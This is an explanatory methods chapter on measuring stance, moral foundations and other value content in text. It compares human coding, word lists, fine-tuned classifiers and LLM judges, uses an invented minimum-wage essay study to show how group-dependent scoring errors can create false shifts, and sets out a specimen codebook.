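# Scoring value content in human-written text with stance classifiers and LLM judges

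## What is being measured, and how scoring errors enter

Measuring value content in text means assigning numbers to the political, moral or cultural positions it expresses. Researchers have long done this with speeches, newspapers and social media posts, and the same method can now be used to study the effects of writing assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who drafts an essay with an assistant's help may defend a slightly different position from the one they would have defended alone. If many people's positions shift in the same direction, the assistant has some influence over what the public appears to think, and scoring the writing is one way to look for that influence.

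Writers do little to limit such influence. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults to write a paragraph on each of three political propositions. For each proposition, the writers also received a paragraph that an AI model had generated from their own rating, notes or draft, and they were told to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, mostly by a few words, and preferred it to their own in 63%.

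Asking writers whether an assistant swayed them would probably reveal little. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that offered suggestions at the cursor and was prompted to argue that social media is good, or bad, for society. Across 1,291 writing sessions, seeing a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers controlled for text that writers had accepted directly. The 19 writers they interviewed had not noticed the influence and felt in full control. A deliberately opinionated assistant presumably influences writers more than a commercial one does, which makes their failure to notice more striking. Even a perfectly self-aware writer could report only on their own mind, not on the text that other people read.

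The assistant affects the text, an instrument turns the text into a score, and the researcher compares the scores of assisted text (anything from a few accepted suggestions to a full draft that the person approved) with those of text that people wrote alone. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this whole process on a small scale in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, gave 55 of them access to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and then had a second OpenAI model, gpt-4o, label each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the assistant than in the control group.

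This inference could fail in more than one way. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may be the most likely to let it write the essay, which would affect who ended up in each group. The labels also came from a model closely related to the assistant, which may share its leanings. Recruiting writers more carefully would not fix this measurement problem.

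Researchers score texts with four kinds of instrument. Human coders read each text and label it according to a codebook, the written definitions and rules for the task. A word list assigns words to categories such as anger or trust, and a program counts the words from each category in a text. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from texts people have labelled and predicts labels for new ones. A judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to label or rate a text, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with gpt-4o.

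### Held, expressed and perceived views

The view a writer holds, the view the text expresses and the view readers take from it can all differ, whether or not the writer used an assistant. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, describe the difference between the first two as one between an attitude, which is a private evaluation of something, and a stance, which is generally a public statement of that evaluation. Researchers usually record a stance as for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a policy.

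*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compares tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 people on Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and vaccines. When coders judged a tweet to be against masks, lockdowns or vaccines, or in favour of Trump, their label matched the person's survey answer over 90% of the time, excluding people whose survey answers were neutral. The coders identified almost none of the neutral people. Some of the mismatch came from timing, since people tweeted in one month and answered the survey in another, and some came from errors by respondents and coders. Tweets and survey answers can also express different things; for example, a parent worn out by homeschooling may tweet bitterly about lockdown and still support it.

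People also adjust what they say on purpose. In the survey for *Silence and Noise* (2026), participants said that their public opinions on social media differ from their private ones. On average, they agreed that they feel inclined to conform, but 29% reported amplifying their true opinions. A researcher therefore cannot assume that expressed views are always milder, or always stronger, than the views people hold.

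Röttger and colleagues compared writers' reported views with the impressions readers formed from their paragraphs. Each writer rated their agreement with the proposition from 0 to 100 before any AI text appeared, so the recorded view was the same for both paragraphs. A separate panel of 10,017 readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales when they read the AI-assisted version. AI assistance also made readers' impressions less accurate relative to what writers had reported about themselves.

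For scoring, value content is the view a text expresses. A shift in that view, or the lack of one, does not show whether anyone changed their mind. The expressed view also differs from the view readers perceive, though less sharply, because coders and judges are readers of a sort. An ordinary reader may mistake a confident tone for an extreme opinion, while a coder follows a codebook that sets out beforehand what counts as taking a position.

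### Why equal errors cancel and unequal ones do not

No instrument applies a codebook perfectly. Call the instrument's score for a text *s*, and call *v* the score that careful human coding under the codebook would give. The scoring error is *e* = *s* − *v*, so every score is the sum of *v* and *e*. Average this over the assisted texts (A) and over the unassisted ones (U), subtract, and the result is

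$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_U = (\bar{v}_A - \bar{v}_U) + (\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_U)$$

or, in words: measured difference = true difference + difference in mean scoring error. This is bookkeeping and rests on no assumption about the texts or the instrument. The word "true" carries a decision, though, namely to treat careful human coding as the standard.

If a judge scores every essay half a point too high, both group means rise by half a point and the difference between them stays the same. The error would badly distort an estimate of the share of essays that favour a policy, but not a comparison of the two groups. An error whose average differs between the groups, called a differential error, is more worrying because it looks just like an effect in the results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through an example with two groups of equal size, in which a model scores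 one group too high by δ/2 on average and the other too low by the same amount. The errors average zero over the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

### An invented study of 4,000 essays

Suppose a research team has collected 4,000 essays on raising the minimum wage, 2,000 written by people alone and 2,000 written with an assistant. A judge scores each essay −1 if it is against the rise, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it is in favour. The essays written alone average 0.10 and the assisted ones 0.30, so the assistant appears to have moved its users 0.20 towards favouring a higher minimum wage. Suppose also that the judge's mean error is −0.02 for the essays written alone and +0.10 for the assisted ones. A real team would not know these errors without human coding.

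| Invented study | Written alone | Assisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Judge's mean error | −0.02 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mean under careful human coding | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The assistant's users express more support for the rise, but only by 0.08. The other 0.12 of the apparent 0.20 shift, or three fifths, comes from the judge.

The judge gives the right score to 90% of the essays in both groups, but its mistakes still produce a false shift between them, because accuracy doesn't reflect the direction of mistakes. Among the 2,000 essays written alone, it scores 120 (6%) one point too low and 80 (4%) one point too high. Most of these mistakes offset each other, leaving a net error of −40 points, or −0.02 per essay. Among the 2,000 assisted essays, it also makes 200 mistakes, but all of them are one point too high, because it counts neutral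 essays as favourable or opposed ones as neutral. The net error is therefore +200 points, or +0.10 per essay.

If the two mean errors were swapped, the measured difference would be 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, and the assistant would seem to have nudged its users slightly against the rise when they actually moved towards it.

If all mistakes are one point in size, 90% accuracy in both groups allows a false shift of up to 0.20, which is as large as the measured difference. To guarantee from accuracy alone that the false shift stays below 0.02, the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time. With 2,000 essays in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures chance variation, is at most about 0.03, so the measured 0.20 would already pass any ordinary significance test. Collecting more essays would reduce the standard error but would not remove the false shift.

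A judge might score assisted essays in particular too high because it is responding to their style. Abdulhai and colleagues counted about half as many pronouns in essays written largely by the assistant. Or the judge may have the same biases as the assistant and score a lukewarm argument as favourable.

### Errors that depend on the group

Epidemiologists draw the line between harmless and harmful errors slightly differently. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, call an error in an outcome non-differential if, among cases with the same true value, the measurement doesn't depend on the group. Another judge for the invented study might miss the position in a tenth of the essays that take one, whether assisted or unassisted, and score those essays 0. This error is non-differential in their sense, yet it shrinks both means by a tenth,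 to 0.108 and 0.18, and the difference from 0.08 to 0.072. Judged by the averages, it is still mildly differential, because it lowers one mean by 0.012 and the other by 0.02. It understates a real shift, but would create none if both groups had expressed the same mix of views. VanderWeele and Li caution that non-differential error often, though not always, biases results towards zero. The errors that can create a large effect where none exists are those that depend on the group itself.

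Ashwin and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had language models code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, and found that the models' errors were related to refugee status and the gender of the eldest child. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, gives the scale of this problem: across 2,407 interviews, errors were correlated with interviewees' characteristics for ten of the nineteen codes. For one code, low educational ambition, the errors were enough to reverse the sign of a relationship. A classifier trained on the human coders' labels made errors of this kind on only one code, which suggests that the interviews were not simply too hard to code.

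Those language models were weak coders, and the best of them averaged 0.41 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. More accurate models may not solve the problem, however. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0, and had three simulated annotators label them. One flipped 15% of labels at random, which produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but their estimates were further from the true value and erred in opposite directions. The one that mostly missed side effects in patients who had taken the drug produced an estimate of 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them in the comparison group produced 1.43.

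Yang and Wang then rescored pupils' essays from a real literacy programme trial that covered 5,494 children in 30 American schools. The effect size for argumentative writing was 0.44 with human raters and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with eight language models. Some of the shortfall may be ordinary noise, which shrinks an effect size without favouring either group. But noise alone does not easily explain the models' ordering. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) did not give the largest estimate, which came from a model with a correlation of only 0.65.

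A research team cannot tell whether its measured shift is real from a single accuracy or correlation figure for the whole sample. It needs the size and direction of the errors in each group, which requires people to label some texts from both. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, likewise argue that claims about how two groups of documents differ need support from human labelling, and the same labels can also be used to correct the estimate.

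## Deciding what to score and writing the codebook

People need a codebook before they can label essays. It sets the standard for checking every score, so two teams with different codebooks can find different effects in the same essays without either making a mistake.

### What to score

The narrowest option is stance. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a stance concerns one target, while an ideology is a stable outlook that covers many. The wording of the target can reverse the label. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) point out in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* that a tweet in favour of "legalization of abortion" is against the "pro-life movement". Stance also differs from tone. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is negative in tone but supports the policy.

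A position on a left-right scale summarises views on many targets. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built such a scale for the answers of language models. They collected 89 political statements and recorded whether agreeing with each was left-wing or right-wing, and whether it concerned economic or cultural issues. For each side they took the share of answers that agreed with its statements minus the share that disagreed. Calling these *B*<sub>left</sub> and *B*<sub>right</sub>, the score is

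$$\frac{B_{right} - B_{left}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose someone responds to five statements from each side. They agree with four left-wing statements and reject one, so *B*<sub>left</sub> is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They agree with one right-wing statement, reject three and are neutral on one, so *B*<sub>right</sub> is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Their score is −0.5. The same sum would work for people's writing, but only if they wrote about many issues. An essay on the minimum wage supplies one economic item and no cultural ones, which is far too little to place its writer on the scale.

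Moral foundations are the moral concerns a text appeals to, whichever side it takes. The original theory, as Bhattacharya and colleagues summarise it, proposed five: care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity (against degradation). Later versions added others, including liberty and proportionality. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values are broader goals that guide what people do. He identified ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

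Cultural content means the details that place a text in a particular way of life, such as customs, foods and names. It is the most loosely defined of these constructs, so a team has to write its own list of what counts. The team also needs to distinguish cultural content from style. Abdulhai and colleagues mention earlier research in which assistants shifted prose towards Western stylistic norms, but an essay changed in this way can still include every festival and dish it originally mentioned.

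| Construct | Invented example sentence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stance on raising the minimum wage | "Small cafés will grumble, but the rise is overdue." | For |
| Left-right position | "The state should leave wages to employers and workers." | Economic, right |
| Moral foundations | "Nobody who works full time should go hungry." | Care |
| Basic values | "With a higher wage my mother could stop worrying about the rent." | Security |
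| Cultural content | "My aunt saves all year to buy sweets for Diwali." | Festival, food |

An assistant can change one of these without changing the others. For example, if it replaces "Nobody who works full time should go hungry" with "People who work hard have earned a decent wage" in an essay that supports the rise, the stance stays the same but the moral appeal moves from care towards fairness. A team that scored only stance would find no effect. Stance is the right construct for the invented study, which tests whether the assistant moves people towards or away from a policy, but a team interested in how people justify their politics would need a different one.

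### Sentences or whole texts

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, split posts about social media into sentences and had crowd workers label each sentence as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both, or neither. Abdulhai and colleagues labelled whole essays. As a compromise, the method in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) uses separate labels for an article's headline, lead, quotations and conclusion to help choose one label for the whole article.

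The choice of unit can change the answer completely. Take this invented post by a café owner:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "A higher minimum wage will push up prices at cafés like mine." | −1 |
| "Some owners will cut shifts." | −1 |
| "I've run my place for eleven years." | 0 |
| "But nobody on my staff can cover their rent on what I pay them." | +1 |
| "So I'm for the rise, and I'd vote for it tomorrow." | +1 |

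The sentence labels average 0, which looks like indifference. A coder who read the whole post would label it +1, since the owner says they support the rise.

Suppose an assistant tightens the post by cutting the first two sentences. The average sentence score rises from 0 to 0.67, while the label for the whole text stays at +1. Both results are correct, because the edit changed the balance of the argument but not its conclusion. A team therefore has to decide whether "shift" means a change in the balance or a change in the conclusion.

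Padding also distorts sentence averages. If a post has five sentences in favour of the rise and an assistant adds five about the history of wage law, the average falls from 1 to 0.5. An assistant that tends to write long introductions would therefore seem to make its users more moderate. Leaving irrelevant sentences out of the average fixes this, much as Faulborn and colleagues left unrelated answers out of their shares. Splitting essays into sentences also adds less information than it seems to, because twenty sentences by one writer are not twenty independent observations.

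One label per essay is the better choice for the minimum-wage essays, because the study is about the position each essay ends up taking. However, a single label doesn't record changes like the loss of the café owner's concessions.

### The middle of the scale

An essay can end up in the middle of a stance scale for four reasons. It may argue both sides without favoring either. It may take no position, for instance by explaining how the minimum wage works. It may be unrelated to the question. Or it may hint at a view too faintly for a coder to identify it.

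Researchers often put several of these cases under one label. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses "neutral" for texts that have no discernible stance, are unrelated, only report information or are too ambiguous to classify. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) has a separate "mixed stance" label for speakers who express both support and opposition, but its "none" label covers neutral, factual and unrelated statements. In *360° Stance Detection* (2018), a dataset of news articles, 48% of examples are neutral and another 11% are unrelated, two groups that many other datasets would merge.

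Merging "neutral" and "no clue" into one label can be reasonable. Mohammad and colleagues originally gave coders both options, and "neutral" required some evidence that the tweeter was neutral. They merged the two because coders marked fewer than 1% of tweets as neutral. People rarely tweet to say they see both sides of an issue, but they do write essays that way, and assistants may well encourage them to.

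The invented study shows how much can depend on this. Suppose careful human coding of its essays gives the following:

| Invented study, human coding | Written alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| For | 39% | 40% |
| Against | 27% | 20% |
| Argues both sides | 8% | 24% |
| Takes no position | 10% | 10% |
| Unrelated | 5% | 1% |
| Cannot tell | 11% | 5% |

Scoring *for* as +1, *against* as −1 and everything else as 0 gives means of 0.12 and 0.20, as before. If the team merges the last four rows into "neutral", the neutral share rises from 34% to 40%, and assisted text looks more neutral. If it gives "argues both sides" its own label and merges the other three, the neutral share falls from 26% to 16%, and assisted text looks less neutral. If it discards the unrelated and unclear essays and calls the remaining middle rows neutral, the neutral share rises from 21% to 36%.

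The full table is more informative than any of these. The assisted writers were three times as likely to set out both sides without choosing one, and much less likely to wander off the subject or leave their view unclear. The first difference might worry someone who wants people to say what they think, but the other two just look like better writing.

Something similar could explain the rise in neutral essays in the money-and-happiness study, whose judge had only three labels. In the appendix, Abdulhai and colleagues print an AI-generated essay with the caption "A neutral balanced take". Its writer had asked the assistant for an introduction with the thesis that people need money for basic needs, but that money alone can't bring true happiness. That is a qualified answer to the question, and the writer chose it. One of the unassisted essays concludes that money can lead to happiness when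 it meets basic needs, and is captioned as arguing that money *can* lead to happiness. The two essays lean different ways, but both give conditional answers. The captions may not match the judge's labels, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it's unclear how much of the increase came from people withholding an opinion and how much from people expressing a qualified one.

Models also have the most trouble telling neutral messages from those that take a side. Li and colleagues tested several models on 2,584 messages from Chinese online conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 confused *for* and *against* 35 times, but confused one or the other with *neutral* 620 times. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 101 and 609. The test doesn't show whether the broad definition of neutral caused these errors, but a team that checked only whether its judge could tell supporters from opponents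 would miss most of the models' errors.

Training data can make this worse. For *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), human coders produced only 350 neutral examples, so the researchers made more by pairing comments with randomly chosen, unrelated topics. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn that neutral means off-topic, which would be little help in scoring an essay that weighs both sides.

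Coders who can't settle on a label can still record which ones seem most likely. The guidelines for *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of replies to rumours on social media, require coders to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and name a second-choice label whenever their rating is 3 or lower. A team can then see which way the doubtful texts lean while still treating them as doubtful.

### The text or its author

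Coders can judge what a text says or what its author probably believes. Mohammad and colleagues asked coders to judge the author's view and let them use indirect evidence, so a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as against Donald Trump. They also counted a tweet as favourable if it only repeated someone else's favourable view. *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on the social network Truth Social, has stricter guidelines. Coders rely only on the post and the comment, and label the position expressed rather than the tone, sarcasm or politeness.

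Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that stance is fundamentally a property of a person, and that researchers mostly label single messages because detailed information about users is hard to get. They see a user's stance as closer to a private attitude and a message's stance as closer to a public statement. They find few studies that infer users' stances, and few datasets that describe users in any depth or follow them over time. They propose having language models infer people's values and moral foundations and then use these to predict stance, and they cite studies in which adding moral foundations improved accuracy.

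This plan makes sense for finding out what people believe, but it would work badly for measuring an assistant's influence on text. A coder who knows that a writer is a union organiser may label a lukewarm paragraph as support for the rise, and would probably have given the same label to the stronger paragraph the organiser would have written without the assistant. The extra information makes the label reflect the writer's views more accurately, but it hides the assistant's effect on the text. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that when researchers profile users from their posts, it is hard to separate the effects of the user's traits from those of the content. If an assistant helped write the posts, some of the traits attributed to the user may be the assistant's.

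Coders who judge the text alone can misread it, because the same words can express support in one community and opposition in another. The team can still tell coders the essay question and the country, which are the same for every writer in the study. If the team also wants to know what the writers believe, it should ask them separately.

### A specimen codebook

A codebook for the 4,000 minimum-wage essays might read as follows.

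- The target is any increase in the legal minimum wage above its current level.
- Read the whole essay and give it one label.
- Judge only what the essay expresses. Do not guess what the writer privately believes or whether an assistant helped.
- Ignore tone, confidence and quality of writing. Count a quoted opinion only if the writer endorses it.
- Rate your confidence from 1 to 5. If it is 3 or lower, add a second-choice label.

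| Label | Use it when the essay... | Score |
|---|---|---|
| For | supports an increase, even with conditions | +1 |
| Against | opposes any increase, even with regret | −1 |
| Argues both sides | gives reasons for and against and does not choose | 0 |
| Takes no position | discusses the minimum wage without arguing or hinting at a side | 0 |
| Unrelated | is about something else | 0 |
| Cannot tell | hints at a side, but not clearly enough to label | 0 |

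Always report the four zero-scoring labels separately.

In hard case 1, an essay gives equal space to the benefits and harms of an increase, then ends, "A modest, phased increase may offer the most balanced path forward." The label is *for* because the writer recommends an increase, and the target covers increases of any size. The cautious wording may lower your confidence rating but does not change the label. If the essay had ended by saying that policymakers must weigh both sides, the label would be *argues both sides*.

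In hard case 2, an essay describes how exhausting it is to work two minimum-wage jobs but never mentions changing the law. The ruling is *cannot tell*, with *for* as the second choice, because the writer may well want a higher minimum wage but could also prefer tax credits or cheaper housing.

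## Scoring with word lists and trained classifiers

People could label all 4,000 minimum-wage essays by hand, but not a million posts. Before researchers began prompting language models, they mostly automated the labeling with word lists and trained classifiers.

### Counting words

A program scores a text for a category such as care by counting how many of its words are on the category's list and dividing by the text's length, so that a long essay doesn't score higher just for being long. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), the best-known program of this kind, covers pronouns, emotions and many other categories. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for the five moral foundations, and the Personal Values Dictionary lists words for Schwartz's ten values.

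Experts chose the words for the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, while the extended version draws on annotations by ordinary readers. According to *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), 654 crowd workers made 73,001 annotations of passages from about 8,000 news articles. Each word's weight for a foundation depends on how often the word appeared in passages that workers had linked to that foundation. The workers often disagreed. For care, two workers gave the same answer about two times in three, which is 0.33 on a scale where 0 means agreeing half the time and 1 means always agreeing.

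Scoring a passage by hand shows how the method works. Suppose a care list contains every word beginning with *protect*, *suffer* or *harm*, and a fairness list contains every word beginning with *fair* or *equal*. An invented essay by an opponent of the minimum-wage rise ends like this:

> Supporters say the rise will protect workers and end suffering. It won't protect anyone. How fair, to lose your job in the name of fairness!

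The passage has 25 words. Three are on the care list, which gives a care score of 3/25, or 12%. Two are on the fairness list, which gives a fairness score of 2/25, or 8%.

| Match | List | How the writer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| protect | Care | Reports the other side's argument |
| suffering | Care | Reports the other side's argument |
| protect | Care | Denies it ("won't protect") |
| fair | Fairness | Means the opposite |
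| fairness | Fairness | Mocks the other side's slogan |

A supporter who sincerely wrote that the rise would protect workers could easily get the same scores. The scores are still of some use, since the irony is itself a complaint about unfairness, and a coder might well mark the passage as an appeal to fairness. But the counts can't measure the writer's stance.

An assistant can also change the counts without changing the argument. If it added 25 words of background before this passage, the care score would fall to 6% and the fairness score to 4%. If it replaced "protect" with "safeguard" both times, two of the three care matches would disappear. These errors would be differential, since only the assisted essays would have them.

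Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, say that word lists remain popular because they need few resources and are easy to interpret, but have very low accuracy. They rely on earlier studies for this and didn't test any word lists themselves. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports many correlations of about 0.1 between moral foundations and word categories such as pronouns and emotion words. A correlation that small is of little use for judging an individual writer, although it might still show up in an average over thousands of texts.

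### Training a classifier

Most trained classifiers start from an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Developers train encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa on large amounts of unlabelled text, usually by having them predict hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune the encoder, training it further on their own labelled examples.

For stance, they add a final layer that computes a number *z* for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities:

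$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the network gives an essay scores of 2.0 for the label *for*, 0 for *against* and 1.3 for *neutral*. These scores convert to probabilities of 0.61, 0.08 and 0.30. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the label that the coders chose.

A team can record the score for the most likely label, here +1, or the expected score, here 0.61 − 0.08 = 0.53. The expected score retains the classifier's uncertainty, but it is trustworthy only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 61% of essays given a 0.61 probability for the label *for* should actually be *for*.

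Researchers usually report results as F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of texts with that label that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Studies then average F1 over labels, though not always over the same ones. Stance studies often average only *for* and *against*.

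### The labelled datasets

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) presents the competition that made stance detection a standard task. At least eight crowd workers labelled each tweet for its stance on one of six targets, such as atheism or Hillary Clinton. *P-Stance* (Li, Sosea and colleagues, 2021) presents a larger set of tweets about three politicians, collected during the 2020 US election. For moral foundations, researchers mainly use a corpus of tweets and another of Reddit comments, both labelled by trained coders.

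| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Coder agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 4,870 tweets | For, against, neither | 73%, or 82% without disputed tweets |
| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets | For, against | 0.60 with "none", 0.81 without |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | About 34,000 tweets | Five foundations | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 17,885 comments | Five foundations | 0.64 to 0.83 |

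The agreement figures use three different measures, so they are not comparable between the stance and moral datasets. The SemEval figures are simple percentages. P-Stance uses Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement. The moral corpora use the measure described above for the news passages. Rare labels can inflate that measure, because coders who almost never tick "sanctity" will agree on it most of the time. When Skorski and Landowska checked whether coders agreed that a text had any moral content, the figures fell to 0.34 for Twitter and 0.38 for Reddit.

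Participants in the 2023 ValueEval competition had to identify which of 20 value categories, largely based on Schwartz's theory, lay behind each of more than 9,000 short arguments. The 2024 competition used sentences from longer texts. Both kinds of text are closer to the minimum-wage essays than tweets about politicians are, but the labels cover values, not support for a policy.

The stance datasets contain few of the hardest cases. Mohammad and colleagues set aside tweets on which fewer than 60% of coders agreed, and Li and colleagues dropped the "none" label after finding that coders struggled to agree on it. Coders of other datasets also struggled to tell whether a tweet took a side. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a set of Arabic tweets, 66% of stance disagreements were between "none" and one of the two sides. In *Will-They-Won't-They* (2020), experts labelled tweets about company mergers and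 most often disagreed over whether a tweet supported a merger or merely commented on it.

A classifier that has only the labels *for* and *against* must give one of them to every balanced essay. Suppose it labels all the *for* and *against* essays in the invented study correctly, and labels three quarters of the balanced ones *for* and one quarter *against*. The mean for essays written alone rises from 0.12 to 0.29, and the mean for assisted essays from 0.20 to 0.40. The shift grows from 0.08 to 0.11, even though the classifier labels balanced essays the same way in both groups, because a larger share of the assisted essays are balanced.

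Classifiers can also score well for the wrong reasons. In the 2016 competition, the best of 19 teams scored 0.678. A baseline that ignored the tweets and gave each target its most common label scored 0.652, because opinions on most targets were lopsided. Scoring each target separately and averaging the results is fairer, and lowers the baseline to about 0.40. *tWTWT* (2021) found that a classifier could match human performance on the merger tweets without being told which merger they were about. The classifier may have relied on words that happened to occur with one label, and an assistant could change those words without changing the writer's position.

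### Results since 2025

In the 2016 competition, a simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and letters scored 0.690, which beat every team. By 2021, BERTweet, an encoder trained on tweets, scored 0.805 on P-Stance, compared with 0.765 for BERT.

Results from newer studies differ on whether trained encoders still outperform prompted language models. In *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.62 on the SemEval tweets and a language model prompted without examples scored 0.56. The gap was wider on the dataset from *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, where they scored 0.73 and 0.56. However, the prompt required the language model to choose neutral whenever the stance was unclear, so a different prompt might have produced better scores.

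Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, found that two fairly weak language models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, had F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.79 on P-Stance without training examples. These scores are about as high as BERTweet's, though the two studies averaged F1 differently. On longer posts from a debate website, none of their five models scored above 0.69.

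*A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that fine-tuned encoders still largely outperform language models when they have a full training set. The language models compared included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, so the conclusion may not hold for current ones. Teams in *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic text, still submitted fine-tuned encoders, as well as prompted models and mixtures of the two. One system used a fine-tuned encoder to find similar labelled examples and then showed them to a language model.

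For moral foundations, Skórski and Landowska compared a fine-tuned encoder, Microsoft's DeBERTa, with several prompted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table gives F1 on Reddit comments. The middle column is for the encoder trained on Twitter data.

| Foundation | Encoder trained on Reddit | Encoder trained on Twitter | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
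| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The encoder beat every prompted model on every foundation when it was trained on data from the platform it was tested on, but it lost most of its lead on Reddit when it was trained on data from the other platform.

Part of the encoder's lead may come from learning how this study assigned labels. A text counted as appealing to a foundation if even one coder said so. The encoder learned that generous rule from thousands of examples, but the prompts given to the other models didn't state it. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska instead estimated the correct labels from the whole pattern of coder disagreement, and found that prompted models missed 19% of moral appeals while the average human coder missed 53%.

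A research team needs scores that follow its own codebook, so a classifier that learns the codebook's peculiarities from examples is useful, provided the team wants those peculiarities. Getting such scores is a narrower problem than determining which instrument recognizes moral content better, which the two papers don't settle.

### Classifying by entailment

Researchers can also use textual entailment to classify stance without training on stance-labeled examples. They take a model trained to predict whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They give it the essay as the first statement and a label written out as a sentence, such as "The writer supports raising the minimum wage," as the second. The probability that the essay implies this sentence is the score for the label *for*. They write similar sentences for the other labels and pick the label with the highest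 probability.

Faulborn and colleagues first used BART-Large, an off-the-shelf entailment model, to sort language models' answers to political statements into *agree*, *disagree*, *neutral* and *unrelated*. They compared its labels with manual ones and found its performance unsatisfactory. They then fine-tuned a classifier on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled, and tested it on 264 others that two of them had labelled independently before resolving their disagreements. The fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 0.93, roughly double that of BART-Large.

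That figure covers only the 182 of 264 answers that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence. The same threshold removed about a third of the full dataset. All the texts were written by language models responding to a specific statement, so the classifier might do worse on essays by people who digress, joke or change direction halfway.

Discarding texts the classifier is uncertain about can distort a comparison between groups. If a classifier for the invented study were uncertain about every essay in the middle and the team discarded them, the means would become 0.18 for essays written alone and 0.33 for assisted ones. The shift would be 0.15, nearly double the 0.08 from human coding, even if every remaining essay were labeled correctly. Faulborn and colleagues' classifier kept many neutral answers, so a threshold needn't distort results this much, but a team should check how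 many essays the threshold removes from each group.

### New topics, platforms and years

Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that researchers often can't collect enough labelled data for each target they want to study. Researchers may then have to use a classifier trained on something else, and P-Stance shows how far scores can fall as a result. BERTweet scored 0.81 on tweets about Joe Biden when trained on other tweets about Biden. It scored 0.73 when trained on tweets about Bernie Sanders and only 0.59 when trained on tweets about Donald Trump, not far above guessing between two labels. A classifier trained on the Trump tweets scored just 0.34 on older tweets about Hillary Clinton.

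Performance also falls when the target stays the same but the year changes. Li and colleagues trained BERTweet on tweets from 2016 and tested it on tweets from 2020 about the same politician. F1 was 0.74 for Trump and 0.66 for Sanders, compared with 0.82 and 0.78 after training on 2020 tweets. They suggest that topics such as healthcare and climate change rarely appeared in the older data. The older training sets were also smaller, which probably explains some of the drop.

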